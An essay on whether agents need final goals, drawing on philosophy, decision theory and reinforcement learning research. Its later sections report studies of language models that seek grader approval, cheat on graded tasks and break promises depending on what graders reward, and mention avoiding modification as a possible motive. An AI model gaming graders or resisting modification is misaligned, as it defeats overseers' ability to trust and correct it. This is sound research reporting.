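Aristotle wrote that "we deliberate not about ends but about means". Aurel Kolnai contradicted him in the title of a paper, *Deliberation Is of Ends*. Hardie thinks that Aristotle's own examples don't fit the rule. Aristotle discusses what people should be willing to endure, and for the sake of what. He condemns Alcmaeon, who killed his mother on his father's orders so that he would not be killed himself. Alcmaeon knew how to stay alive, but he had to decide what he was not prepared to do even to save his life.

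Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, takes Aristotle's notion of choice to cover the different ways people specify their end. This kind of thinking is common. A retired nurse might want to do something useful with her time. Before she can look for means, she has to decide what would count as useful. She considers sitting on a hospital committee and teaching adults to read, and realises that teaching is what she had in mind, or at least what she has in mind now. In her case, being useful will consist in teaching.

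Philosophers call a step like this, or like a putt in a round of golf, a constitutive means. People can easily mistake it for evidence for (b), because they say "for the sake of" about parts of an end as well as about ways of bringing it about. The nurse takes the bus for the sake of the lesson, and she gives the lesson for the sake of doing something useful. But the lesson, unlike the bus ride, is part of what she set out to do, so she can give it both for the sake of being useful and for its own sake.

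Dewey made a similar point about schools in *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, where he describes studies as ingredients of a worthwhile life instead of means to it. He thought pupils should at some time enjoy arithmetic for its own sake, as they should enjoy poetry. If they only ever treated it as a means, he thought, they would miss some of what it can do, and it would be less useful to them later.

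Some parts of an end are not ends themselves. A pianist may dislike one page of a sonata and play it only because it belongs to the piece. If she plays the sonata for its own sake, the chain of reasons stops with the sonata.

A vague end can usually be made specific in many ways, so the nurse's decision may look arbitrary. Richardson's dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends* proposes that a person should specify an end in the way that best fits all her other ends, guided by a trained eye for her situation. Richardson (1994) develops this into a theory of how people can reason about final goals. If the nurse also wants to meet people younger than herself and keep her evenings free, a daytime reading class fits these ends better than a committee that meets at night. Her other ends have then helped her decide what being useful will involve, but the class isn't a means to free evenings,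 since she could have those by staying at home.

This method works only if an agent has several ends, or at least one that is already fairly definite, so it would not help an agent whose only end was the vague one of becoming more intelligent.

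## Decision theory with no final goal specified

Decision theory also needs an end to start from, and its standard equations show what happens when there isn't one. For an agent with a settled policy, the value of a state, or the total reward to expect from there on, obeys

V(s) = R(s) + γ × E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the state that comes next and E is an average over the possibilities. R(s) is the state's worth in itself, and the other term is its worth as a means. If all value were instrumental, as version (b) of the reduction thesis implies, R would be zero everywhere and only the other term would remain.

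### When every reward is zero

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the values don't grow without limit. Let M be the largest size any value reaches, ignoring sign. Each value is 0.9 times an average of other values, so none can exceed 0.9M in size. But one of them has to reach M, so M must be 0, and so must every value. The same is true for any γ below 1, and for an agent that picks the best action at every step. The agent is then indifferent between all its options, like the agent in the two-room world when every state had the same reward.

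Discounting also implies that eating is worth nothing to an animal that eats only to live and lives only to eat. Its values must satisfy V(eat) = γV(live) and V(live) = γV(eat), so V(eat) = γ²V(eat), which is true only if V(eat) = 0, because γ is less than 1.

The proof does not apply to the coin collector, who wants each number of coins only as a step to the next, because her values can grow forever. If one coin is worth 1 to her, two could be worth 1.11, three 1.23, and a hundred and one about 37,600. Each value is 0.9 times the next, so the equation is satisfied at every step. But the values −1, −1.11, −1.23 and so on also satisfy it, and they would make having more coins worse for her. She never receives a reward in either case. Economists call an asset price of this kind a bubble, because only the expectation of a higher price later supports it.

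### Where the rooms get their value

Without discounting, states can have value although none of them carries a reward, provided the process comes to an end somewhere. Imagine three rooms in a row, A, B and C, with an exit at each end. Leaving by the left exit is worth 0 and leaving by the right exit is worth 1. A walker tosses a coin in each room to decide which way to go. The rooms have no reward of their own, so

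V(A) = ½ × 0 + ½ × V(B)

V(B) = ½ × V(A) + ½ × V(C)

V(C) = ½ × V(B) + ½ × 1

The first equation makes B worth twice as much as A, and the second then makes C worth three times as much as A. Putting these values into the third equation gives ¼ for A, ½ for B and ¾ for C. These are also the walker's chances of leaving by the right-hand exit.

The rooms have only instrumental value, all of which comes from the exits. If we swap the exits' values, the rooms are worth ¾, ½ and ¼. If we make the right exit worth 8, they are worth 2, 4 and 6, and if we make both exits worth 0, the rooms are worth 0 too. If we close the exits, so that the walker has to turn back at A and C, the equations hold whenever all three rooms have the same value, whatever that value is. The walker would then have no reason to prefer one room to another.

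The 1 on the right could stand for whatever the walker can do in the street outside, so a follower of Land might object that the exits are only where we stopped drawing the map. But extending the map only moves the exits further away.

The example also shows why instrumental value is easy to count twice. As *Terminal vs instrumental* explains, final value is usually local, so we can judge an event's final value without looking at its consequences. Someone who walks from A through B and C to the right exit gets a value of 1. Adding the rooms' values would give ¼ + ½ + ¾ + 1 = 2½, which counts the same exit four times. Someone who paced between B and C would also seem to gain value with every step.

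One version of decision theory has no final outcomes. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, the value of a possibility is the average of the values of the more specific ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities. If a holiday has a ¼ chance of being sunny, which is worth 8, and a ¾ chance of being wet, which is worth 4, the holiday is worth 5. A sunny holiday could in turn be crowded or quiet. In the mathematician Ethan Bolker's version, we can keep dividing possibilities forever, so none is completely specific, and the value of each is an average of the values of more specific ones.

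A sunny holiday is a particular way of having a holiday, not a further result that the holiday helps to bring about. So this is not the decision theory that version (b) needs, though it may look like it. The averaging rule also restricts the values without supplying them, since it would be satisfied if every possibility were worth 0. To get any other values, we have to know what the agent prefers.

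### Agents that maximise their influence

Some researchers have tried to design agents that behave sensibly without being given a task. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a "universal utility function". They noticed that sugar is useful to a bacterium, status to a chimpanzee and money to a person because each gives its owner more options. Their function therefore measures how much an agent can influence what it will later perceive.

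The measure treats the world as a communication channel. The agent chooses a sequence of n actions, A, and afterwards gets a sensor reading, S. Its empowerment is

max I(A; S)

where I is the information, in bits, that the reading would give about the actions, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a certain result, this is just the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent could bring about. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, describe an agent in a maze of 100 squares that can sense its position. Its empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 bits, where it can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits, where it can reach 46.

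*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) applied empowerment to a standard control problem, a cart with a pole hinged to its top. Engineers usually tell the controller to keep the pole upright, but in this paper its only instruction was to maximise empowerment. Salge and colleagues list pole balancing among the problems this approach has solved. It presumably works because a controller can do more with an upright pole than with a fallen one.

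This is an achievement, but the controller still has empowerment as its final goal. Salge and colleagues begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open. An empowerment maximiser would also want the corkscrew, but it would never open a bottle for the sake of the wine. It calculates where it could do the most and goes there, without having to do any of it. Klyubin and colleagues' original paper gives a similar example of an animal living in complete darkness. If sensors use resources, selection for empowerment would remove the animal's eyes. But if the animal could produce a flash that its eyes could see, selection would preserve both, whether or not they were useful for anything else.

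The inventors of empowerment suggested that evolution gives organisms too little feedback to prepare them for every situation, so a general liking for options might serve as a stand-in for survival and reproduction. The liking would then have evolved as a means to those ends, but an animal that wanted options whether or not they helped it survive would have them as a final goal. Salge and colleagues also warn that an empowerment maximiser will not seek out a state that its designers want if the state offers few options.

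### The choices inside the definition

Although nobody specifies a task, someone has to choose the agent's sensors, and this choice largely determines what the agent tries to do, as a goal would. In another of Salge and colleagues' examples, an agent moves around a grid with a box in the middle. If it can push the box but can't sense where the box is, its empowerment is the same everywhere, so it has no preference about where it goes. If only the sensors change, so that it can sense the box's position, its empowerment is higher near the box, and it approaches. If the box is too heavy to push, it is just an obstacle, and the agent prefers to be elsewhere.

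*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes the sensor as what "selects the components the agent seeks to control". Klyubin and colleagues had recognised in 2005 that whether two actions have different results depends on what we count as part of the result. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if we consider only which page is showing, but different results if we include the feeling in each hand. They decided to count whatever the agent itself can perceive. This convention is reasonable, but it means that an agent with different senses would want different things.

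The designer also chooses how far ahead the agent looks. With a horizon of one step, an agent can't distinguish an open field from a small locked room whose walls are a step away. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the maze could reach every square from every other, so its empowerment would be log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, wherever it stood. It would then be as indifferent between actions as an agent with no rewards. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because all-powerful agents find no structure in the world to guide them. This is awkward for Land, because an agent that wants only the power to do things, and already has as much as its world allows, has no reason to choose one action over another.

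Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an assistant trying to maximise a person's empowerment may give her enormous influence over things irrelevant to every goal she might have. Suppose it can install either a lift that serves eight floors or a panel of 20 coloured lights. The lift gives her 3 bits of empowerment, and the lights give her 20 because they have about a million settings. The assistant would choose the lights even if her only possible goal was to reach another floor.

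Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure based on how likely the person would be to achieve each goal on a list of candidates if she pursued it. That measure would favour the lift, but only because someone has put getting to other floors on the list. In their simulations of randomly generated environments, the measures they compared agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

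A final goal can be hard to notice. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) uses a common type of model in which the agent receives a bonus for behaving unpredictably, on top of its rewards. If we set all the rewards to zero, the agent will prefer a building where every room has four doors to one where every room has two, because choosing at random among four doors earns it 2 bits of bonus per step instead of 1. The bonus is the agent's final goal, even though the agent appears to seek options without having one.

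### A mind made of shared subgoals

In 2025 the AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed giving an agent top-level goals of the same kind as instrumental ones. Suppose a woman's only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. She doesn't care if the oven melts once the cake is done, but she does care if it melts while she is out buying cocoa powder, because she still needs it. Her instrumental goal of getting cocoa therefore comes with an unstated condition that she should not ruin the other things she will need.

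Wentworth and Lorell then imagine the agent in a restaurant. Cooks and waiters with many different goals all need clean pans and clear floors, so an agent that avoids spoiling such things will mostly keep out of everyone's way, whatever they are trying to do. The same policy might work for the whole world. Wentworth and Lorell ask whether the agent would need a final goal at all if it did.

I think decision theory does need a final goal. When a cook is making a cake, the cake determines what counts as spoiling something. Without that goal, the cook needs another way to decide which things matter and how much. Suppose two cooks both need the last six eggs, or cleaning the pans would use the hot water someone else needs for pasta. Keeping eggs and saving hot water are both useful for many goals, so their usefulness doesn't settle what to do. A designer could give each one a weight, but a list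 of things with weights is a utility function.

The designer could instead calculate the weights by averaging over the goals that people might have, much as Turner and colleagues' POWER averages over reward functions. The result then depends on which goals are included. In the row of three rooms, if half the walkers want to leave on the right and half on the left, each room has an average worth of ½, so there is no shared subgoal. If most want to leave on the right, being in C becomes a shared subgoal.

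We can also apply the substitution test to the finished agent. Suppose everyone leaves the restaurant for good. If the agent keeps scrubbing pans that nobody will use, clean pans are one of its final goals. If it stops, it was cleaning them for the cooks, and its final goal was something like helping other people get what they want. The proposal is attractive because this second agent might be much safer than a machine with a goal of its own. But the list of convergent means determines little by itself, since Land uses it to predict an intelligence that takes resources for its own growth, whereas Wentworth and Lorell use it to describe one that keeps resources usable for others.

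### Hiding the end in the steps

Anyone trying to infer an agent's final goal from its behaviour has the further problem that a means can be written into the rewards without changing what the agent does. Fu and colleagues restate a theorem of Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell from 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

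r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The extra terms don't change the best policy. The agent receives γΦ(s′) when it enters a state and gives back the same amount, after discounting, when it leaves. When the discounted terms are added up along a path, everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state, which no choice can affect. This cancellation also makes the method safe, while simply adding a state's value to its reward is not. Marklund and colleagues' agent could stay in the instrumental state and collect the added reward at every step, whereas here it would gain nothing by waiting.

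Suppose the three rooms have only one exit, on the right, with a prize of 100 for leaving by it. This time the agent chooses which way to go, and γ is 0.9. C is worth 100, B 90 and A 81. If we use these values as Φ, and count the outside as 0, then going right from A earns 0.9 × 90 − 81 = 0. Going right from B also earns 0. So does leaving from C, because subtracting C's value of 100 cancels the prize. Going left from B earns 0.9 × 81 − 90 = −17.1. The agent now seems to dislike going left and not to care about leaving, but it still takes the same route out.

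Designers use such terms to speed up learning, since an agent that gets feedback at every step doesn't have to find the goal by chance. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a function based on empowerment as Φ. Used this way, empowerment can guide the agent's learning without changing which policy is best, so it remains a means.

### Changing the maze

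If the surroundings never change, an observer can't distinguish the agent that wants the prize from the one that dislikes going left. But suppose someone builds a wall between B and C and moves the exit and its prize to the left of A. An agent in B that wants the prize will go left to the new exit. An agent whose rewards are attached to its actions still earns 0 for trying to go right from B and −17.1 for going left, so it will push against the wall forever.

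Fu and colleagues studied this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches an expert and tries to infer the expert's reward function. They prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, and the program considers only such rewards, it can recover the true reward up to a constant. They assume that the expert takes better actions more often than worse ones according to a precise rule, so even its mistakes give information about the reward. They also require every pair of states to be linked, either directly, because the agent could reach both in one step from the same state, or through a chain of such links.

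A chessboard shows why the links matter. Imagine a piece that must move one square up, down or sideways every turn, so it alternates between black and white squares. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the piece gets −10 on each black square and 9 on each white one. From a black square, its total is −10 + 0.9 × 9 − 0.81 × 10 + …, which equals −10 whatever route it takes. From a white square, its total is always 0. The piece therefore behaves exactly like one with no preferences, even though it has a final goal. If the rules let it stay where it is, it would stop on the first white square it reached.

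The experiments support the theorem. In randomly generated worlds with 16 states, the program recovered the true reward when it could consider only rewards for states. When it could also consider rewards for particular actions, it learned a mixture of ends and means, and after the rules of the world changed, an agent trained on that mixture did little better than one acting at random. In another test, the expert had to pass to the left of a wall to reach a target, and the researchers then moved the wall so that the only way past was on the right. Only the agents trained on rewards for states reached the target consistently. The others headed for the old route, which was now blocked.

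The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run forwards, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. An ant trained on the recovered reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring about 130. An ant that kept the old way of moving scored −59. An ant trained on the true reward could score about 316, so the recovered reward was useful but did not capture the whole of the original goal.

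This is a machine version of the substitution test. An agent that wants the target stops taking the left-hand route when it no longer leads there. But the method assumes that final goals concern states rather than actions. It would fail for a dancer who wants to perform a certain movement for its own sake, because the program would look for a place she was trying to reach.

Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that only a reward for states can work however the rules change. This seems too strong as stated. If we calculate the extra terms from the room the agent actually ends up in, using the same Φ, they still cancel after the exit has moved. Pushing against the wall from B gives a reward of 0.9 × 90 − 90 = −9 at every step. Going left gives −17.1, but the agent gets this back by leaving through the new exit, since 0.9 × (100 − 81) = 17.1. Leaving is therefore better than pushing against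 the wall, and the agent leaves. A reward for actions that made sense only in the old surroundings does fail.

### Observation and competence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure how much watching an agent could reduce an observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal. They trace the remaining uncertainty to two causes: different goals may lead to the same behaviour, or different behaviour may have outcomes that look the same.

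The two machines beside the lake illustrate the measure. One has the goal of making ice, and the other has the goal of warming the water. If we think a machine is equally likely to have either goal, we need 1 bit of information to know which it has. We learn 0 bits while both are charging their batteries, and the whole bit when one starts to chill the water and the other to heat it. We therefore learn the least about a machine's final goal by watching it pursue convergent means.

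Now suppose the machines' wires are crossed, so that the one that wants ice heats the lake and the one that wants warm water freezes it. We can still tell the machines apart perfectly, but each fails completely to get what it wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this holds in general, because swapping the outcomes doesn't change the amount of information. An observer who didn't know about the wires would conclude that each machine wanted the opposite of what it actually wants. To infer a goal from behaviour, we have to assume something about how competent the agent is and what it believes.

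### Trading beliefs against desires

This dependence on beliefs is present in the basic formula of decision theory. An agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

where P(w) is the probability it assigns to each way the world might be, and U(a, w) is how much it would like the result of its action there. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* asks what entitles us to split an agent's preferences into these two parts. Part of the answer is an assumption called Independence, that what someone prefers to happen in one possible world doesn't depend on what would happen in the others. If she would rather have cake than pie when a coin lands heads, that mustn't change with what she gets for tails. This allows us to consider each world separately. But a choice depends only on the product of P and U, and many pairs of numbers have the same product.

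Jessica Taylor, a researcher who has written at length on Land, uses this to show that beliefs and desires can be exchanged. We can choose any feature of the world, such as rain, and double the weight the agent gives to every rainy world. We then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 and halve how much the agent likes or dislikes everything that happens in the rain. All the expected utilities change by the same factor, so the agent makes the same choices.

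For example, a woman thinks there is a 20% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella causes her 3 units of annoyance, and getting wet causes 10. Her expected annoyance is 0.2 × 10 = 2 if she leaves the umbrella at home and 3 if she carries it, so she leaves it. Her neighbour thinks the chance of rain is 1 in 3, but everything annoys him half as much when it rains. Getting wet therefore causes him 5 units of annoyance, and carrying an umbrella causes 1.5 on wet days and 3 on dry ones. His expected annoyance is 5/3, or about 1.7, if he leaves the umbrella and 2.5 if he carries it. Both figures are the woman's divided by 1.2. The neighbours will make the same decision about umbrellas, raincoats and anything else that depends on the weather.

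Showing them both a weather forecast doesn't help us tell them apart, because if each updates correctly, the factors of 2 in the neighbour's beliefs and ½ in his desires remain. We need a further assumption. We might assume that people who have kept a record of the weather for years expect rain about as often as it falls, which would rule out the neighbour's beliefs if it rains on one day in five. Or we might assume that an umbrella is equally annoying to carry in all weathers, but that is already an assumption about what he wants.

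Taylor adds that we could describe all agents as having the same utility function and differing only in their beliefs about what has utility. This would give every agent the same final goal, which Land might welcome, but it wouldn't make that goal intelligence or power. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that makes staples would both aim to produce whatever has utility, but they would still compete for the same steel, because one would believe that paperclips have utility and the other that staples do.

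The exchange matters more for the distinction between means and ends, because wanting something as a means depends on a belief about what it leads to. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who offer to pay a million dollars for every paperclip we make, to show that people could easily work out how to make a great many. In Taylor's version, the payment comes in the far future, perhaps in another universe, so someone who accepted the offer would behave much like someone who wanted paperclips for their own sake. If we convinced her that the aliens were bankrupt, she would stop, which would show that she wanted the paperclips as a means, but we couldn't use this test if no evidence could shake her belief in the payment.

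We can also attribute a final goal to anything by inventing a reward function that gives it 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for doing anything else. A stone lying in a field would then maximise its reward perfectly by lying there. Such a goal explains nothing, because we can specify it only after watching what the agent does. The goal that Fu and colleagues' program attributed to the ant was more informative, since it produced forward movement in a body that the program had never seen.

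A defender of version (b) would need evidence of an agent that wants each thing only for the sake of the next, and nothing for its own sake. Suppose she finds a machine that keeps gathering energy however its circumstances change, and always uses that energy to build equipment that gathers more. Its behavior would fit her claim that all its goals are means, but a machine whose final goal was to increase its energy supply would behave the same way for as long as she could watch.

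## How a means becomes an end, in evolution, people and trained AI systems

A machine's behavior may never show whether it wants energy for its own sake, but its history could explain how it came to want energy. Land's claim that nature has only ever produced final goals by enlarging instrumental ones conflates two processes. In one, a person turns his own means into an end, as when a miser comes to love money for itself. In the other, evolution produces a want because it helped an animal's ancestors survive and have children. This is why a baby wants milk from its first day, without ever having wanted it as a means to something else.

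### Wants that natural selection produced

An animal can taste sweetness at once, but it can't tell how eating a berry will affect the number of its grandchildren, because that effect comes long after the meal. Animals that liked sweet things ate more ripe fruit, had more energy and raised more young, who inherited the liking. They didn't need to want descendants for this to happen. People probably came to want status in much the same way. Those who enjoyed respect worked for it, and respect brought them allies and mates.

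Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) draw the same comparison in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, noting that people care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. They cite earlier work by Satinder Singh and colleagues, who observed that an agent with limited experience or computing power often does better at its true task if it learns to pursue a substitute goal. A creature that wanted only descendants might therefore leave fewer than one that wanted food, sex and the company of its children.

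When an animal's surroundings change, its wants can stop producing the effects that led selection to favour them. In 1983 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with brown beer bottles, whose colour and dimpled glass resemble a female's wing cases. The attraction to shiny brown surfaces spread because it led earlier males to females. A male on a bottle presumably has no beliefs about offspring, so he is neither using the bottle to get them nor mistaken about whether it will produce any.

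Land's claim is true of the beetle only in a loose sense. The beetle's attraction to shiny brown surfaces helped spread its genes, but genes don't want anything, so those surfaces were never anyone's instrumental goal. A commenter under Pollack's post pointed out that evolution shaped the Omohundro drives too, so the loose sense also covers them. Fear of death spread for the same reason as love of one's young. If evolving because it was useful made love less real as a purpose, the same would be true of survival.

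### Money, virtue and the sea

John Stuart Mill described how a person's own means can become an end in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He wanted to show that people desire only happiness for its own sake, so he had to explain why some people seem to desire virtue that way. He compared virtue with money. Money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it for what it will buy. But it accompanies so many pleasures that they come to enjoy having it, and they may eventually want to possess it more than to spend it. Mill thought that people could come to love virtue through the same kind of association, with much better results for others. He argued that they then desire virtue as a part of happiness, so happiness remains the only end.

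His account requires that people wanted something from the start, because money becomes attractive through pleasures that were already attractive. This limits Land's claim. A person's first goal can't have begun as a means to another of her goals, because she had no others. If she acquires two goals together, one as a means to the other, the other is final from the beginning. (Two goals that served only each other would give her no reason to pursue either.) So at least one of her final goals must have come about in some other way. Land can avoid this conclusion by counting usefulness to genes as instrumental value, but then the means was not anyone's goal before it became an end.

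In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), the sociologist Georg Simmel asked why money so easily turns from a means into an end. He argued that someone with a long series of steps ahead of her does best to concentrate on the next one, and meanwhile she loses sight of the end. In his view, money is also especially prone to this change because it has no use of its own and can serve almost any purpose, while a tool like a hammer is good for only a few jobs. The miser enjoys this open possibility and would lose it by spending. Money also can't disappoint him the way a new coat might, because it has no qualities that could fall short.

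Simmel's explanation supports Land better than the single sentence Land offers. If the most general means are the most likely to become ends, we should expect people to start wanting power, wealth and knowledge for their own sake. Omohundro's list also consists of general means. But a means can repel people because it is so general. Simmel discussed the early Franciscans, who saw every worldly temptation in money and came to value poverty for its own sake.

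In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport named this change the functional autonomy of motives. One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. The sea is now an end by the substitution test, because he has the income without the voyages and wants the voyages anyway. Allport was arguing against psychologists who explained adult motives as disguised forms of a few early needs. He compared a motive's origin to the seed of a tree, which no longer feeds the tree once it has grown. Land relies on the same kind of history, but Allport drew the opposite conclusion from it. The sailor's need for wages explains how he came to love the sea, but the sea is now a final goal that he didn't have as a boy.

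Experiments with animals show how a means becomes attractive. In 1938, B. F. Skinner described an experiment in which rats repeatedly heard a click as food arrived. He then gave them a lever that produced the click without the food, and they learned to press it. Psychologists call a stimulus like the click a conditioned reinforcer. But the rats gradually stopped pressing, because the click lost its attraction once food no longer followed. By Hume's criterion, the click therefore behaved like a means, although its attraction faded slowly, and conditioned reinforcement alone doesn't explain the sailor.

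Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertisements, described a raccoon that behaved somewhat like a miser in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). It had learned to drop a coin into a box in return for food. When they required two coins, the raccoon held on to them and rubbed them together, sometimes for minutes, even though this delayed its meal. The Brelands thought that an instinct for handling food had taken over. If they were right, the raccoon was treating the coins as food and did not value them for their own sake, as a miser does.

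### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues produced similar hoarding in software. They adapted a video game in which an agent moves through a maze picking up keys, each of which opens one chest and then disappears. The agent got a reward for each chest it opened and nothing for keys. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. The researchers then tested it, without further training, in mazes that had twice as many keys as chests.

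The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although only half of them could be of any use. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was already carrying, while chests remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues don't count the surplus keys, but their graph shows that the agent earned much less reward in the new mazes than in the old ones.

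The ratio of keys to chests helps to explain the behaviour. In a maze with 4 keys and 8 chests, the agent can open 4 chests. A fifth key would let it open another, but a ninth chest would add nothing. An agent that valued keys, and opened whatever chests it came across, would therefore do about as well as one that valued only chests. In a maze with 8 keys and 4 chests, the fifth key is useless, but training had not prepared the agent for that. Delay also made little difference, because the discount factor was 0.999, so opening a chest 100 steps later reduced its value by only about 10%.

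In another game, the coin that gave the reward was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and when the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Running right had been a way to reach the coin, and it replaced the coin as the agent's goal because training had never separated the two. A means should be less likely to become an end if it often fails or if agents can often do without it.

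One could say that the first agent still wanted chests and was acting on an outdated estimate of how useful keys were. Its network was fixed during the test, so it couldn't have corrected the estimate, and its behaviour alone can't show which description is right, as Taylor's exchange of beliefs for desires suggests. The coin agent may not have had a single goal. One part of it estimated how much reward to expect, and gave the highest value to standing at the end wall. Another part chose its actions, and when the researchers made the wall passable, this part sent the agent straight through it in all 114 cases.

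A better test is whether a goal survives further training that no longer rewards it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object such as a red cross in small mazes, then retrained copies of them to reach a different object. They tested 108 agents with pairs of objects, most of which the agents had never been trained to reach. Agents tended to go for objects with the colour or shape of their first goal, even if their second goal had neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more, and they valued the second goal's new feature less than they would have if the goals had shared nothing.

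The preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and the scores predicted which object it would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. These agents resemble Allport's sailor, but their old goal was easier to keep because the second-stage mazes in this comparison contained only the new object, so preferring the old one did them no harm. The result shows that a goal can outlast its usefulness when keeping it has no disadvantage.

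### A grader's approval

For a language model in reinforcement learning, a grader's approval is a very general means, like money, because training strengthens the answers that the grader scores highly, whatever the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, tested whether models come to pursue this approval even against other people's wishes (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, July 2026). They made two copies of a model and trained them further on invented documents. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in a program, while the company's leaders prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse.

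If the first copy writes comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The reversal controls for the possibility that documents about comprehensions might make any model use them more often. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tasks. That model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

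They then applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In one honesty test, a model could finish a coding task only by using a tool it had promised not to use. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in late versions than in early ones.

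This doesn't show that approval had become a final goal. Højmark and colleagues say that a model might value approval for itself or seek it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. Their definition doesn't separate the two, and their method varies what the grader likes without controlling for what approval might lead to. To apply the substitution test, researchers would need to convince a model that approval had no further consequences, or that it could get those consequences without approval. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that anyone who finds reward-seeking models plausible should also take seriously models with closely related motivations.

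The effect may not be general either. For a course project, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, this model cheated inventively on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It misbehaved on those too when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. Unlike a miser's love of money, its cheating seems limited to situations where it expects to be graded.

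### Why varied training favours general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Training diversity may be one source of such pressure. *Physics of RL*, a post built around a toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

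A simplified calculation shows how training on many tasks could favor a general strategy over task-specific habits. Suppose a model can solve each kind of task either with a habit specific to that task or with a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. Every habit starts with a weight of 100, and the general strategy starts with a weight of 1. Each round of training uses one task and doubles the weights of that task's habit and the general strategy. After 20 rounds on a single task, both weights have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 100 times as strong. If the 20 rounds are spread evenly over ten tasks, each habit doubles only twice and reaches 400, while the general strategy doubles 20 times and passes a million.

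In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can similarly make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, even when it starts out very rare.

This provides a mechanism for Simmel's point about general means, and it is probably the best support that AI research offers for Land's claim. The mechanism works only if a model can learn the general strategy once and reuse it, because relearning it for every task would remove the advantage. The strategy must also help with most of the tasks. Seeking approval helps with every graded task because each has a grader, but gathering resources wouldn't help with a set of short puzzles. And if a model ends up seeking approval for its own sake, training has given it a new final goal.

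### Values that were never useful

Land wrote that nature has never produced a final goal in any other way, so a single exception would refute him. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that shows where to look for an exception. Balls of several sizes fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes, and only the smallest, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, and their colour does not help them through.

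Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same can happen to a model's traits. They derive a formula for how the average level of a trait changes in one training step, and it turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that we can see in the answers themselves, it is

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how much of the trait an answer has, ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together.

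Suppose 50 of a model's 100 answers are polite, and 40 of the polite answers are correct but only 20 of the blunt ones. Training rewards only correctness. One step makes each correct answer 1.2 times as likely and each wrong one 0.7 times as likely, so the 60 correct answers become 72 and the 40 wrong ones become 28. The number of polite answers rises from 50 to 40 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.7 = 55, although politeness didn't make any answer correct. The rise, as a share of all answers, is 0.05, which equals the covariance between politeness and the factor by which training changed each answer's likelihood.

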